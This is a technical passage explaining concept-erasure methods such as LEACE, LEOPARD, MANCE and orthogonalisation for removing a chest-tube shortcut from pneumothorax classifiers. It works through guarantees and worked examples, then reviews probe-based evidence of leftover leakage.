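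The guarantee is about average loss, which differs from AUROC and accuracy. Suppose a single feature $h$ remains after the projection. Among images without a tube, $h$ is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Among images with a tube, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the best logistic probe gives a constant output and has an AUROC of 0.5. But the score $-h$, which is also linear, has an AUROC of 0.81 for the tube. He and colleagues warn of this possibility. It requires lopsided distributions and cannot happen if $h$ follows a bell curve within each group.

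The guarantee is narrower for continuous confounders. If the features have zero covariance with the patient's age, a linear regression trained on squared error cannot predict age from them, but the theorem does not cover other losses.

### Traces that averages miss

Suppose a feature is 0 in images without a chest tube, 1 when there is a tube on the left, and -1 when there is a tube on the right, and that the two sides are equally common. Images with and without tubes then have the same average feature value, so linear guardedness holds before any projection, even though the square of the feature identifies every tube.

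With a linear head, such a trace cannot make the groups' average scores differ, but it can still make the yes-or-no decisions differ. For example, if the head uses this feature as its score and flags every image above 0.5, it flags half of the images with tubes and none of the others.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied when a head's decisions can reveal a confounder that linear probes cannot find in the features. Log-linear models are logistic regression and its extension to several classes, and features are log-linearly guarded when no such model predicts the confounder from them better than a constant guess. They prove that if the features are guarded, the decisions of a two-class head don't reveal the confounder either. Such a head compares a linear score of the features with a threshold, so guessing the confounder from its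 decision amounts to using a linear classifier on the features, which guardedness ensures is no better than a constant guess.

However, that proof requires the features to be guarded against predictors that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of the threshold an image falls. Equal averages don't ensure this. In the example with left and right tubes, the averages are equal, but a threshold still separates many of the images.

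With more than two classes, the result fails even for a linear head. Ravfogel and colleagues' counterexample has four clusters of images, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the images in the upper right and lower left clusters show a tube and the others do not. If the clusters are the same size and equally far from the centre, the images with a tube and those without both have their average at the centre. A head with four classes and the weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ picks the class with the highest score. Each score is linear, but picking the highest is not, and the predicted class identifies the quadrant and therefore whether there is a tube.

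Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any case where several lines or planes divide the feature space into regions that each contain images of only one group. Some multi-class head then reveals nearly everything about the confounder. They prove that such a head exists, but they don't prove that training for a medical task would find it. Using separate yes-or-no outputs for several findings doesn't remove the risk, because two outputs can together reveal the quadrant even if neither is informative alone.

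Nonlinear layers after the projection make leakage even easier. A network can compute the absolute value of a feature by adding two ordinary units, one that passes on only positive values and one that passes on only negative values with the sign reversed. This is enough to recover the left and right tubes. A correction at an intermediate layer, which P-ClArC allows, therefore has no guarantee for the final score.

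*LEACE* describes a partial remedy called concept scrubbing, which applies the method at every layer. The developer fits LEACE at the first layer, corrects the features, passes them to the second layer and fits LEACE again there. Each correction changes the input to all later layers, so corrections fitted separately on the original network may fail when combined. Scrubbing removes a trace as soon as a layer has made it linear, but it does not protect against predictors that use nonlinear traces in the final features.

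### Nonlinear erasers and their costs

If no predictor of any kind can recover the confounder from the features, no later layer or head can either. Nonlinear erasers are designed to meet this stronger condition, which requires the two groups to have the same distribution of features, not just the same average.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the idea of an orthogonal projection but choose it differently. Their method, LEOPARD, writes the projection as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has one column for each of the $r$ dimensions to keep, and minimises

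$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

The first term is a penalty, with a weight $\gamma$ that the developer sets, that keeps the columns of $U$ close to length 1 and nearly at right angles to each other. The second, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the projected images are within each group with how similar they are across groups. With the usual measure of similarity, it is zero only if the projected images have the same distribution in both groups. After training, the algorithm replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest exact projection.

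A projection can remove a nonlinear trace only by discarding the dimensions that carry it, along with anything else those dimensions contain. In LEOPARD, a smaller $r$ removes more of the confounder and more of everything else. Saillenfest and Lemberger say no value of $r$ is best for all purposes. The method can also leave a small difference between the averages, so they recommend running a version of LEACE first.

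Obliviator (2025) looks for the confounder in a nonlinear expansion of the features. According to *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), it approximates this expansion with random wave functions and repeatedly projects out the directions in it that best predict the confounder. The output may have a different number of features from the input, in which case a fixed head would no longer fit and the developer would have to train a new one.

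Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, changes each image's features in many small steps without reducing their number. A small neural network, the probe, learns to predict the confounder, and its gradient shows how to move the features to change that prediction. MANCE then finds the image's nearest neighbours among the original features, estimates the directions in which those neighbours vary, and keeps only the part of the step along those directions. It also limits the step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. The idea is that real images fill only a thin region of feature space, and that moving features outside it damages other information. MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds, since removing the most obvious trace of the confounder can expose others.

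In tests on text and photographs of faces, Avitan and colleagues report that the strongest version of MANCE, which starts with LEACE, removed more than Obliviator did at the same limits on collateral damage. The drawbacks are repeated training and a neighbour search for every image in every round. MANCE also has no equivalent of the equal-averages theorem, so the evidence for its protection comes from the particular probes that researchers have trained.

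*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a guarantee for a different design, which trains an encoder to compress the features into a code and a decoder to rebuild them from the code and the confounder label. If the code is statistically independent of the confounder and the decoder rebuilds the features exactly, then no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can use the code to predict the confounder better than it could without the code. Under one further mild condition, decoding the same code with the other confounder label changes the confounder but leaves everything the code represents unchanged. A network trained on a finite set of X-rays will only approximate independence and exact reconstruction.

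*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, features could contain the confounder in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Chest X-ray features are unlikely to be that contrived, but the example shows why protection against one family of nonlinear probes may not extend to another. Earlier erasers fitted with one kernel (a function that measures similarity) often failed against probes that used a different one.

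### A worked example with pneumothorax and tubes

All of these methods have a problem when the confounder is associated with the disease. For mean projection, the problem comes from the mixed direction described earlier, and a two-feature example shows how this affects the classifier's scores. Suppose a pneumothorax shifts the features by $e = (2, 0)$ and a chest tube shifts them by $t = (0, 1)$. The encoder separates the two perfectly, and a head with weights $(1, 0)$ detects the disease and ignores the tube.

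Pneumothorax rates are 88% with a tube and 11% without one, as in CANDID-PTX. The average features are then $(1.76, 1)$ with a tube and $(0.22, 0)$ without, and their difference is

$$\delta = (1.54, 1).$$

Most of this "tube direction" is pneumothorax. Mean projection removes it and leaves one coordinate, along $u = (0.54, -0.84)$, which is at right angles to $\delta$:

| Average image | Original features | Coordinate left |
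|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax, no tube | (0, 0) | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | (0, 1) | −0.84 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | (2, 0) | 1.09 |
| Pneumothorax, tube | (2, 1) | 0.25 |

The disease adds 1.09 to this coordinate and a tube subtracts 0.84. Images with and without tubes both average 0.12, so the removal has worked in the sense of the theorem. But a treated pneumothorax now scores on average only 0.25 above an image with neither tube nor disease. Suppose images are normally distributed around the average for their combination of tube and disease status, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The original head then had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting pneumothorax among images with the same tube status. On the remaining coordinate, the AUROC for distinguishing pneumothorax from images with neither tube nor disease is 0.78 if the pneumothorax is untreated and 0.57 if it is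 treated.

The projection also made the classifier's score depend on the tube, which had no effect on it before. If the head with weights $(1, 0)$ stays fixed, then after the projection a pneumothorax raises the score by 0.59 and a tube lowers it by 0.46.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions as long as the two effects simply add up. As before, $\delta = t + \beta e$, where $\beta$ is the difference in disease rates between images with and without the confounder, here 0.77. Every projection that achieves linear guardedness has $P\delta = 0$, which gives

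$$Pt = -\beta\,Pe.$$

After the projection, a tube cancels 77% of any effect the disease still has. This is true for every linear head, because the ratio of the two effects doesn't depend on the head.

### Why guarding overall and within each label group conflict

He and colleagues prove a more general result, which does not require the effects to add up. Take any linear score of the corrected features. Let $m_1$ be its average over images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and $m_0$ its average over images with neither. Let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the amounts by which pneumothorax raises the average score with and without a tube. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the disease rates with and without a tube, the overall average scores of the two tube groups are $m_1 + \pi_1 d_1$ and $m_0 + \pi_0 d_0$. Linear guardedness makes them equal, so

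$$m_1 - m_0 = \pi_0 d_0 - \pi_1 d_1.$$

Now suppose that the average score also doesn't depend on the tube among patients with the same disease label. Then $m_1 = m_0$ and $d_1 = d_0 = d$, and the equation becomes

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,d = 0.$$

If disease rates differ between the tube groups, $d$ must be zero, so the score has no linear disease signal. More generally, when the confounder and the disease are associated, guardedness overall, guardedness within each label group and a linear disease signal cannot all hold.

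Even a perfectly fair score would be higher, on average, for patients with tubes, because more of them have a pneumothorax. Overall guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so an offset has to cancel the difference. In the worked example, the disease signal on the remaining coordinate is 1.09, and the offset is $-0.77 \times 1.09 = -0.84$.

He and colleagues also estimate which comparisons suffer. Suppose that the disease raises the score by $\Delta$ standard deviations in both tube groups and that the scatter follows a bell curve. Then the AUROC for ranking treated pneumothoraces above images with neither tube nor disease is

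$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. As $\beta$ approaches 1, this falls to 0.5. The opposite comparison, between untreated pneumothoraces and images with a tube but no disease, has $1 + \beta$ in place of $1 - \beta$ and becomes easier. On the counts of CANDID-PTX, the pairs that become harder make up 39% of all pairs of an image with pneumothorax and one without. Those that become easier make up 0.6%, so the gain can't make up for the loss.

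A similar equation for the features as a whole shows why SPLINCE does not escape. Let $r$ be the share of images with the disease, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the shares with a tube among images with and without the disease. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariances between features and tube within these two label groups, and $\delta_y$ the difference between their average features. For any features,

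$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = (1-r)\,c_0 + r\,c_1 + r(1-r)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\delta_y.$$

The last term is the part of the covariance that comes from the disease. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the average features still differ between the label groups, $c_0$ and $c_1$ must cancel the last term, so at least one of them is nonzero. SPLINCE leaves $\delta_y$ unchanged, so the last term stays at full size.

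In the worked example, $\delta_y$ is $(2, 0.38)$. After SPLINCE, a pneumothorax moves an image by 1.41 times this vector, and a tube moves it by −1.09 times the vector. The numbers are larger than with mean projection, but the tube still cancels 77% of the pneumothorax's effect.

A perfect nonlinear eraser would have the same difficulty. He et al. prove that features fully independent of the tube must still carry information about it among patients with the same label, provided that tube and disease are associated and the features carry information about the disease. LEOPARD, Obliviator and MANCE all try to make the features uninformative about the confounder across all images, so getting closer to that goal would not resolve the conflict.

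Removing the association between confounder and label from the data doesn't guarantee that projection removes the confounder within each label group either. Suppose a tube shifts the features by $(1, 1)$ in patients with pneumothorax and by $(1, -1)$ in those without, and that half of each group has a tube and half of all patients have the disease. The average shift is $(1, 0)$, so mean projection removes the first feature but leaves the second, where a tube still adds 1 in patients with pneumothorax and subtracts 1 in those without. LEACE leaves some linear trace of the tube within at least one label group whenever the shifts in the two groups point in different directions.

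An experiment in *LEACE* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of guardedness. It removed gender from a language model's features for short biographies and measured how often a classifier correctly identified each profession for women and for men. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the corrected features raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 0.158. The features were the same before and after retraining, so linear guardedness did not determine how equally the classifier treated men and women in the same profession.

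### Removing the confounder within each label group

The two kinds of guardedness conflict, so the developer has to choose between them. For a diagnostic classifier, guardedness within label groups is usually the better goal. Patients with tubes have pneumothorax more often, and a good classifier should reflect that, but it should not score two patients with the same disease differently because one of them has a tube.

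He and colleagues' task-conditional LEACE aims for this. It replaces the confounder label $z$ with two new variables, one for each label group:

$$T_w = \begin{cases} z - \rho_w & \text{if the disease label is } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad w \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Subtracting $\rho_w$, the share of images in that label group that have a tube, gives each variable an average of zero within its group. The covariance of the features with $T_w$ is then $c_w$ times the share of all images that are in the group. Making both covariances zero removes the linear association between the features and the tube within each label group. It does not require removing the last term of the earlier equation, which comes from the disease.

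Ordinary LEACE can already remove several variables at once, so it solves the new problem directly:

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\,(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}(h - \mu).$$

The symbols $\Sigma$ and $\mu$ are defined as in LEACE, and $P_C$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by $(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}c_0$ and $(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}c_1$, the two within-group covariances after whitening. The method removes at most two directions and, like LEACE, changes the features as little as its constraints allow. Fitting requires both labels for every image, but the same correction then applies to all images, so a new X-ray needs neither a diagnosis nor a tube label. If each label group had a separate eraser, choosing the right one for a new X-ray would require its diagnosis or a prediction of it.

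In the worked example, both within-group covariances point along $(0, 1)$. Task-conditional LEACE removes that direction alone, and the first feature keeps the full disease effect of 2 with no effect from the tube. A linear probe can still predict the tube from the result, because the averages of the two tube groups differ by 1.54. But the entire difference comes from the disease. In general, the covariance that remains is

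$$\mathrm{Cov}(h', z) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h', y),$$

where $y$ is the disease label. This is exactly as much linear association with the tube as the disease signal implies.

The method also removes disease information where the within-group tube directions overlap with the disease direction after whitening. It guarantees only linear removal, so nonlinear traces of the tube can remain within a label group. With a yes-or-no disease label, the method still cannot separate the tube from the severity of the disease.

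Another approach is to transform the features so that the confounder and the disease overlap less before removing the confounder. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures the overlap by erasing one concept with LEACE and computing what fraction of a probe's ability to predict the other is lost. It then trains a transformation of the features that lowers this fraction. Applying the transformation before several existing erasers raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points and left a similar amount of the erased concept behind. He and colleagues' theorem still applies to the transformed features, so if those features are guarded overall and keep a linear disease signal, some trace of an associated confounder must remain within a label group.

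### From the fitting data to new patients

All these guarantees are exact only for the images used to fit the correction. LEACE makes the two averages equal on those images, but they won't quite match on new images because the developer estimated $\delta$ from a limited sample.

He and colleagues estimate the size of this error. Rescale the features so that each has a variance of about 1 within the groups and no two are correlated. With $n$ images, a share $p$ of which have the confounder, each of the $d$ entries of the estimated $\delta$ has an error variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$. The projection removes the estimated direction, and the part of the true $\delta$ that it misses has a squared length of about

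$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

This does not depend on the length of $\delta$, provided that $\delta$ is long compared with the error. A strong confounder thus leaves about as much behind as a moderate one, and the leftover grows with the number of features per image in the sample. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a linear score that pointed exactly along the leftover would have an AUROC for the confounder of

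$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right).$$

For an eraser with 768 features fitted on all of CANDID-PTX, the formula gives 0.71. With ten times as many images and the same share of tubes, it would give 0.57. He and colleagues treat the formula's value as a rough upper reference, because a real probe would have to learn the leftover direction from its own data and would do worse.

Task-conditional LEACE estimates a direction separately in each label group, so its error is larger. The formula gives 0.76 for the images with pneumothorax and 0.93 for those without it, only 170 of which show a tube. In the second group, the error is so large that the approximation may not hold. A developer who wants protection within label groups needs many images of the rarest combination of label and tube status, and adding more X-rays without tubes barely helps.

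The same error affects predictions of how much AUROC the projection loses. In simulations with 64 features and 40,000 images, He and colleagues' formula for the loss of AUROC across tube groups was off by 0.003 on average. With about 31 images per feature, the tube groups' averages no longer matched well on new data, and the formula overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029. This is because an imperfect projection removes less of the disease signal as well as less of the confounder.

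Random errors in the confounder labels shorten the estimated difference of averages, but it still points along $\delta$ if the mislabelled images are otherwise typical of their true group. Labels from another network are riskier. If that network tends to label patients who have a pneumothorax as having tubes, the estimated direction tilts further towards the disease.

A projection fitted at one hospital can fail at another where tubes and disease occur together more or less often, and more images from the first hospital cannot correct for this. Suppose the projection from the worked example is used at a second hospital, where the difference in pneumothorax rates between patients with and without tubes is 0.30 instead of 0.77. The difference between the two groups' average features is $(0.6, 1)$ there, but the projection still removes $(1.54, 1)$. On the remaining coordinate, images with tubes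 now average 0.51 less than images without them, so a linear probe can find the tube again. The task-conditional correction would still work, because the within-group direction $(0, 1)$ is the same in both hospitals. This requires the tube and the disease each to have the same effect on the features in both hospitals.

A new scanner may change those effects. If it shifts every image's features by the same amount, the differences between groups stay the same, and the developer may only need to adjust the alarm threshold. But suppose a tube shifts the features by $(0.5, 1)$ on the new scanner instead of $(0, 1)$. A correction that removes only $(0, 1)$ leaves the 0.5, so a tube now has a quarter of the effect of a pneumothorax on the corrected features. The classifier would regain part of its shortcut, even though the correction still satisfies the theorem exactly on the images used to fit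 it.

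## Evidence from probes that try to recover the confounder

The equal-averages theorem covers only linear predictors and the images that the developer used to fit the projection. Nonlinear predictors might still recover the confounder, and linear ones might recover it in new patients. The most common test is to train a probe to predict the confounder from the projected features. If the probe's AUROC is close to 0.5, the developer concludes that the removal worked.

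A tube probe's score doesn't always show whether projection removed the information about tubes. The probe may score 0.5 because that information is gone, but also because the algebra guarantees that score or because the probe is too simple to detect what remains. Where tubes and pneumothorax tend to occur together, a probe may score well above 0.5 by detecting only the pneumothorax.

### A test that LEACE always passes

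Suppose a developer fits LEACE on a set of chest X-rays and then trains a logistic probe to detect the tube from the corrected features of the same X-rays. The corrected features now have the same average for images with and without tubes, so the best logistic probe gives every image the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

He and colleagues ran this check for seven combinations of encoder and dataset and got exactly 0.5 every time. A different result would have revealed a bug in the code, but 0.5 doesn't show whether the confounder could be recovered in new patients or by a nonlinear probe. INLP has a similar problem, because it removes directions until a linear probe fails. If a linear probe then fails on the same images, that only confirms that the procedure stopped when it should have.

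### Regression coefficients of exactly zero

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) has the same circularity, though it is harder to spot. The study tried to remove age, sex and race from the features of three chest X-ray encoders, using images from CheXpert and MIMIC, another large public collection. Before the correction, a linear probe predicted sex from the features of Google's CXR Foundation Model with an AUROC of 0.979 on the MIMIC test set. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.507, and linear probes for race and age failed as well.

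The study also trained linear heads for several diseases and regressed their scores on age, sex and race. With the original features, ten more years of age raised the predicted odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) by 52%. After the correction, every coefficient was 0 with a p-value of 1. The paper took this as evidence that the correction had removed the information about age, sex and race.

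The method guarantees these zeros. Orthogonalisation replaces the feature matrix $H$ with what a regression on the confounders $Z$ cannot explain, so

$$Z^\top H' = Z^\top H - Z^\top Z\,(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top H = 0.$$

A linear head with weights $w$ gives the scores $H'w$ plus a constant. Apart from the constant, the coefficients from regressing these scores on $Z$ are

$$(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top H'w = 0,$$

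whatever the weights are. A head with random weights would have passed the same test.

The study corrected the test images using a new regression on the test patients' ages, sexes and races, so the equations hold on the test set too. Testing on other patients therefore didn't remove the circularity, as it normally would. If the regression includes a constant, every linear score has the same average for men and women in the test set, so an AUROC near 0.5 was almost inevitable. A nonlinear probe could have given a different result, but the study used only linear probes.

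The correction did not guarantee any particular result in the study's comparison of patient subgroups. For one encoder, the AUROC for pleural effusion in one subgroup was 12.54% below the overall value before the correction and 7.76% below it afterwards. Most such gaps shrank, but some remained even though every coefficient was zero.

### What the disease label gives away

A more informative test needs new patients and nonlinear probes. It also needs a better benchmark than 0.5, because anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube.

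Take one random image with a tube and one without, and rank them by disease label alone. As before, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the pneumothorax rates with and without a tube. The label ranks the pair correctly if only the image with the tube shows a pneumothorax, which has probability $\pi_1(1-\pi_0)$. It ranks the pair wrongly with probability $(1-\pi_1)\pi_0$, and all other pairs tie. For a positive association, the AUROC is therefore

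$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\pi_1 - \pi_0}{2} = \frac{1+\beta}{2}.$$

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. For a negative association, $|\beta|$ replaces $\beta$. On CANDID-PTX the ceiling is 0.886, so a probe for the tube could reach that score even if the features contained only the diagnosis.

If the features contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, a probe can exceed the ceiling only by chance. Its ranking of images with the same diagnosis is unrelated to the tube, and it can't separate the two diagnoses better than the label does. A score above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, meaning that the features contain information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

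There can be leakage even when the score is below the ceiling, because the probe may separate the two diagnoses badly and still detect tubes within each. AUROC is computed over pairs of one image with a tube and one without. On CANDID-PTX, only about a fifth of these pairs have the same diagnosis, so ranking them correctly barely changes the overall AUROC.

The conditional AUROC uses only those pairs:

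$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{n_{01}n_{00}\,A_0 + n_{11}n_{10}\,A_1}{n_{01}n_{00} + n_{11}n_{10}}.$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the probe's AUROCs for detecting the tube among images without and with pneumothorax, respectively. The first index of $n$ is the disease label and the second is the tube label, so $n_{01}$ is the number of images with a tube but no pneumothorax. A value clearly above 0.5 means that the features contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. A value of 0.5 may mean that they contain no such information, but it can also result from a weak probe or from averaging an AUROC above 0.5 in one group with one below 0.5 in the other.

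The weights can give a small group a lot of influence. On CANDID-PTX, the images without pneumothorax contribute 53% of the pairs, even though only 170 of those images show a tube.

### Probing images from new people

He and colleagues present their experiments as a privacy problem. A hospital wants to share image features so that others can detect pneumothorax, without revealing which patients have been treated with a chest tube. An attacker tries to infer this treatment from the features. In practice, the attacker is a probe, so the results also apply to a developer who wants to know whether a shortcut is still available.

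The researchers divided the patients into five groups and used each in turn as the test set. Each time, they split the remaining patients into part A (80%) and part B (20%). They trained the erasers and the disease probes on images from part A, and the tube probes on images from part B. The tube probes were therefore tested on patients whose images had not been used to fit either the probes or the erasers.

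The researchers trained two versions of each tube probe, a logistic regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The probes received only the features in the unconditional test, and the features plus the correct disease label in the conditional test. In each round, the researchers kept whichever version did better on validation images from part B.

The larger of their two datasets, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of the faces of 10,177 people, with labels for 40 attributes. One attribute stood in for the disease and another for the confounder (for example, smiling and high cheekbones). The researchers used 20% of the people for exploration and did not use the other 80% until the main experiment. Of 100 attribute pairs chosen beforehand, 85 had enough images in all four combinations of the two attributes.

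After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser. On new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Linear probes could therefore recover little about the attributes, but small neural networks could still recover them.

Most of the 85 pairs were only weakly associated, with an average imputation ceiling of about 0.55, so the other attribute can't explain the neural networks' success. The conditional AUROC was also high, between 0.860 and 0.900. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained, measured as the distance of the conditional AUROC from 0.5.

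### Recovering the chest tube

On CANDID-PTX the association is much stronger. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, which its developers trained on chest X-rays without using disease labels. None of the three encoders in the experiment had CANDID-PTX in its documented training data. The AUROCs on new patients were:

| Probe | Original features | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
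| Tube, from the features alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, logistic probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe, images without tubes only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

After LEACE, the features clearly still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The conditional AUROC was 0.771, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.744 to 0.797. He and colleagues estimated how high it could go by chance by repeating the test with probes trained on tube labels shuffled within each diagnosis group, which gave a threshold of 0.578. Comparing the unconditional result, 0.804, with the ceiling of 0.886 would not have revealed this leakage.

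The unconditional test also ranks the two erasers in the wrong order. Task-conditional LEACE appears to leak more (0.857 against 0.804) because it is designed to keep the part of the association that comes from the disease. Within diagnosis groups, the two erasers leaked about equally.

LEACE and task-conditional LEACE differed much more in how much they hurt pneumothorax classification. LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042. About 73% of LEACE's loss came from pairs in which one image had a tube and the other didn't, as the theory predicts. The AUROC for ranking treated pneumothoraces above images with neither tube nor disease fell from 0.949 to 0.614 with LEACE and to 0.887 with task-conditional LEACE.

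Part of any drop from 0.907 could be the loss of the shortcut, which a developer would want. The last row of the table avoids this problem because it includes only images without a tube. The drop there was still 0.078 after LEACE and 0.032 after task-conditional LEACE, so both erasers removed some real disease information, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to find. A neural network recovered most of it, since its overall AUROC for pneumothorax fell by only 0.021 after LEACE.

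Task-conditional LEACE had a smaller advantage on CelebA. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it cut the linear probe's loss on mixed pairs by about two thirds. For the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

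Some of the conditional leakage on CANDID-PTX comes from sampling error in fitting the eraser. To separate this error from the leakage that LEACE allows by design, the researchers ran a follow-up analysis in which they refitted LEACE and task-conditional LEACE on images that included the test images, and kept the tube probes' training images separate. After LEACE, a logistic probe still scored 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After task-conditional LEACE, the same probe scored 0.502 and 0.483, respectively.

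Both erasers met their mathematical guarantees on the images used to fit them. But even on those images, a neural network could still predict the tube after task-conditional erasure, with a conditional AUROC of 0.655. Linear erasure did not remove all information about the tube for any of the three encoders.

### From encoding to use

Tube probes test only whether the features encode the tube. He and colleagues also measured how well the linear pneumothorax probe's scores ranked images by tube status. With the original features, the AUROC was 0.909, above the ceiling of 0.886 for a score that depends only on the diagnosis. The pneumothorax score therefore varied with the tube, or with something that accompanies it, among patients with the same diagnosis.

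This is closer to evidence that the probe used the tube, but as in other comparisons between patients, the size of the pneumothorax may explain part of it. After task-conditional LEACE, the AUROC was 0.835, which is below the ceiling, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining score depends on the tube.

The medical evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the validation images used to choose between tube probes included only one to nine such images. That was too few to choose by conditional AUROC, so the researchers used unconditional AUROC instead.

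For the two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, this rule sometimes picked the weaker probe. It gave conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, whereas the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. The researchers had also explored CANDID-PTX before fixing their plan, which they had avoided doing with most of CelebA. The leakage is well above the noise threshold, but its exact size is uncertain, and other confounders may behave differently.

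### When the correction adds the confounder

When He and colleagues applied orthogonalisation to CANDID-PTX, neural networks recovered the chest tube better than they did from the original features. The conditional AUROC, measured within diagnosis groups, rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

The earlier additive example, with a tube effect of $t = (0, 1)$ and a disease effect of $e = (2, 0)$, shows how this can happen. Orthogonalisation subtracts $\delta = t + 0.77e = (1.54, 1)$ from every image with a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the effect of a tube changes from $t$ to

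$$t - \delta = -0.77\,e = (-1.54, 0).$$

The tube's own effect is gone, but 77% of the disease's effect has been subtracted from every image with a tube, whether or not the patient has the disease. The stronger the disease signal, the easier this makes it to detect the tube. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the AUROC of the best linear probe for the tube within a diagnosis group rises from 0.76 to 0.86.

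Projection calculates the corrected features from the original features alone, so it can't add information about the tube, though it can make the tube easier for a simple probe to find. Orthogonalisation uses each image's tube label in the calculation, so the label can end up in the corrected features.

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with tabular data, where subtracting a confounder's fitted effect from each feature is a standard step. In an extreme test, they used the prediction target itself as the confounder. A small decision tree predicting whether bank customers would take out a deposit had an AUROC of 0.75 before the correction. Removing the target's effect should have made prediction harder, but the AUROC rose to 0.98. The corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

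Features with few distinct values can leak the confounder after projection. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.30 in images without a tube and 0.32 in images with one. Subtracting the group averages leaves −0.30 or 0.70 without a tube and −0.32 or 0.68 with one. Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe can't detect the tube, but a decision tree can identify every image with a tube from the second decimal place. Skewed features can leak too, because a few extreme values shift a group's average, and subtracting that average then shifts all the other images in the group.

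Leakage of this kind was common in Hamdan and colleagues' tests. When they used the target as the confounder, performance rose for decision trees on eight of ten public datasets and for small neural networks on seven. When they used artificial confounders only partly correlated with the target, they found signs of leakage on five of the ten. In a medical example, correcting speech features for depression made the features appear better at predicting attention deficit hyperactivity disorder than they were.

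Hamdan and colleagues propose two checks. In the first, the developer shuffles each feature across the samples, which destroys any real relationship with the target, and then applies the correction. On the bank data, the tree scored 0.52 on shuffled features without the correction and 0.98 with it, so the correction must have supplied the information. But the check can miss leakage. In one simulation, it detected none, even though leakage from the correction had by itself raised the share of variance that a tree explained from 0.29 to 0.42.

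The second check replaces each feature with the value that the regression predicts from the confounder. If these values predict the target better than the original features do, Hamdan and colleagues take this as a sign of leakage. But when the confounder is the target, the predicted values are just rescaled copies of the target. The AUROC of 1.0 that Hamdan and colleagues report for the bank data was therefore inevitable, just as a linear probe inevitably scores 0.5 after LEACE.

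When the confounder is a chest tube and the disease is pneumothorax, leakage could make the disease classifier look better after the correction. A nonlinear head could detect the tube from the corrected features and use it to predict pneumothorax. A higher AUROC for pneumothorax would then mean that the shortcut had become easier to use.

### What a successful probe relies on

Even perfect accuracy does not show which features a probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe for the confounder can use the main task's features even when the confounder's own features are enough for a perfect score.

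Suppose an encoder has one feature for the disease and one for the tube, and the images fall on four points:

| Image | Disease feature | Tube feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | −1 | 3 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | −1 | −1 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | −3 |

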